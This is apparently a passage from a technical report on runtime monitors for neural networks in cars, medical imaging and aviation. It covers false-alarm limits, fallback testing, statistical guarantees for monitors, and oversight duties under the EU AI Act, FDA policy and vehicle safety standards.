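The second factor is the *operational profile*. A test set of mostly foggy or noisy images has the wrong profile, however large it is. The safety case should therefore report coverage for each kind of failure in the table above, with an estimate of how often each occurs. A gap is acceptable if it is covered by another monitor that is named in the safety case.

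Engineers should set the allowed false-alarm rate according to how the system is used, because people switch off or ignore a monitor that interrupts them too often. A car that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If the company tolerates one needless stop in 100 hours of driving, only one check in 3.6 million may cause one, and this limit applies to all the monitors combined. No per-image monitor described so far has a false-alarm rate close to this low. Engineers can require an alarm on several images in a row before the car reacts, which removes brief false alarms but delays the reaction. Waiting for five images takes half a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres.

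Finally, someone has to test the fallback, because a correct alarm prevents harm only if the response works:

share of errors made safe = coverage × (share of real alarms after which the fallback succeeds)

If the monitor catches 90% of errors and the fallback succeeds 95% of the time, the system handles about 86% of errors safely. But real alarms tend to come in bad conditions. If the fallback succeeds only 70% of the time in heavy rain, the system handles only 63% of errors safely there, even if the monitor works equally well. Tests on dry roads would not reveal this drop. The Cruise car's fallback had presumably worked well after ordinary collisions, but it pulled the car over with a pedestrian underneath.

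### The objection that the monitor is also a learned component

If engineers cannot verify a neural network, it seems odd to make it safe by adding another one. Panels of networks, activation monitors and forecasting models all learn their behaviour from data, so they can fail without warning, like the primary network. They may also have been trained on the same flawed data.

One reply is that not every monitor is learned. A stopping-distance check, for example, is ordinary software that engineers can verify by standard methods. This is a good answer for braking but not for recognising a haemorrhage, because nobody can write an explicit rule for detecting one.

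The monitor also has an easier task than the network. It only has to detect when an output is unreliable, not find the right answer, and it can reject the output when uncertain. An unnecessary alarm is usually less dangerous than a wrong output, as long as the fallback is safe and false alarms stay within the allowed limit. A monitor that rejects every uncertain output will soon reach that limit.

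Bensalem and colleagues go further. They argue that errors in neural networks are so easy to find that no network alone is likely to justify a guarantee, whereas a network with a monitor might. Their proposal extends box abstraction, the method that groups typical internal activity into ranges. Some boxes enclose activity from correct answers and others activity from wrong ones. The monitor accepts an input that falls in a correct box and rejects one that falls in a wrong box. For each box, engineers then calculate a guarantee of the form

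P(error rate in the box ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

so that with δ = 5%, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most ε.

One of the tools they suggest is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number m of fresh test inputs that a box needs for its true error rate to exceed the measured one by at most e:

m = ln(1/δ) / (2e²)

With δ = 5%, a margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 inputs per box, and a margin of a tenth of a point takes 1.5 million. If a box contains no errors, a sharper calculation can show an error rate below 1% with only about 300 inputs, or below 0.1% with about 3,000. Collecting this many inputs per box is feasible for a few large boxes but not for thousands of small ones. The guarantee does not cover inputs that fall outside every box. Those need a second calculation, and the researchers leave combining the two calculations to future work.

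All such guarantees hold only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the guarantee no longer holds, and the monitor's output may not show this. A learned monitor therefore needs tracking over many cases as much as the primary network does.

The objection means that adding a learned monitor saves less testing than it may seem to, though it does not rule such monitors out. Showing directly that a system makes fewer than one undetected error in 10,000 inputs takes about 30,000 labelled inputs, as many as testing the monitor in the example above. Engineers can save work by collecting errors deliberately, for instance in simulation, but they must then show that those errors resemble the real ones.

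### Human oversight and monitoring in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses, such as biometric identification.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use, notice anomalies, override their output and stop them in a safe state. Makers must also enable those people "to remain aware" of automation bias. Automatic monitors could help a maker comply, but the article does not require them. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is meant to keep the two checks independent. There are exceptions for police and border work.

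The organisation that uses the system also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still miss errors, and the article sets no minimum for how many they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names the awareness duty as one that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check. A reader study like Taib's would be one way to check it.

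The European Commission's *Article 72* covers tracking over many cases. It requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. It does not require a check on each input.

Most of this is not yet in effect. The amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It does not list Article 72, which sets the monitoring duty, among the postponed articles. But it postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect before the same dates. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

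Three other parts of the amendment matter for monitors:

- A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. A haemorrhage detector that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
- For aircraft and cars, the Act leaves most requirements to the laws of each sector, so Articles 14 and 72 do not bind their makers directly. The amendment moves machinery, which can include industrial robots, into the same group. New machinery rules must reflect the Act's requirements by 2 August 2028.
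- A "safety component" now includes any part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A learned monitor seems to fit that description, so in a product that requires outside assessment, the monitor might itself count as high-risk AI.

Technical standards are meant to turn these duties into something a maker can test. Only one standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

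### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA's established rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Such reporting works poorly for silent failures, because nobody reports a haemorrhage that both the AI and the radiologist missed until someone traces the harm back to the scan.

The FDA's more recent policy concerns updates. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes in advance how it will modify an AI device and test the result. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that if a change to an approved device follows the plan, it needs no new supplement to the approval, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's final guidance on these plans, from August 2025, is not binding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to include monitoring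 protocols in their plans. That seems wise, since an updated network makes different errors, and the old panel or threshold may not suit it.

The FDA guidance that deals more directly with monitoring is still a draft. MedTech Dive reports that the draft, published in January 2025, covers monitoring after deployment and that the FDA plans to finalize it. The FDA put the final version on the B-list of an agenda, behind its top priorities. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has included AI in its guidance plans for fiscal year 2027.

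The FDA is also still asking which methods to use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists its questions, which include what to measure in real clinical use and when to have human experts review cases. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked similar questions about generative AI devices. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that regulators have no central way to track the more than 1,600 authorised AI devices after deployment, and that the FDA has now contracted for one.

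These efforts mainly concern tracking over many cases rather than checks on each scan, and human review is one source of answers for that tracking. Fang and colleagues treat both tracking and checks on each scan as necessary.

### Aviation and road vehicles

A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives non-binding guidance on machine learning, covering AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Dario and colleagues cite its definition of the operating domain and its emphasis on detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the guidance favours the first two of their three runway monitors. In their experiment, simple versions of those two did barely better than random rejection, so an applicant should measure how many errors a monitor catches as well as whether it enforces the domain.

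In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications for AI. The amended AI Act also requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take its high-risk requirements into account, including those on human oversight.

Several voluntary standards apply to road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, as with most neural network errors. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both to AI in vehicles. It calls for an argument that the AI is safe, and covers both protective measures in the system's design and monitoring in the field.

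Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023, before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, that standards offered high-level principles and left the choice of methods to interpretation. ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific, but it still does not prescribe a particular monitor or a minimum coverage. This is reasonable because the right minimum depends on the fallback and on how often the network errs, but it leaves assessors to judge each company's numbers without a common benchmark.

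UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It likewise lets the maker choose the monitors, but it calls for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the case. For example, a company might claim that its cars enter closed lanes less than once in ten million miles. If the fleet exceeds that rate, the claim is false, and the company has to correct the car or the argument even if nobody has been hurt.
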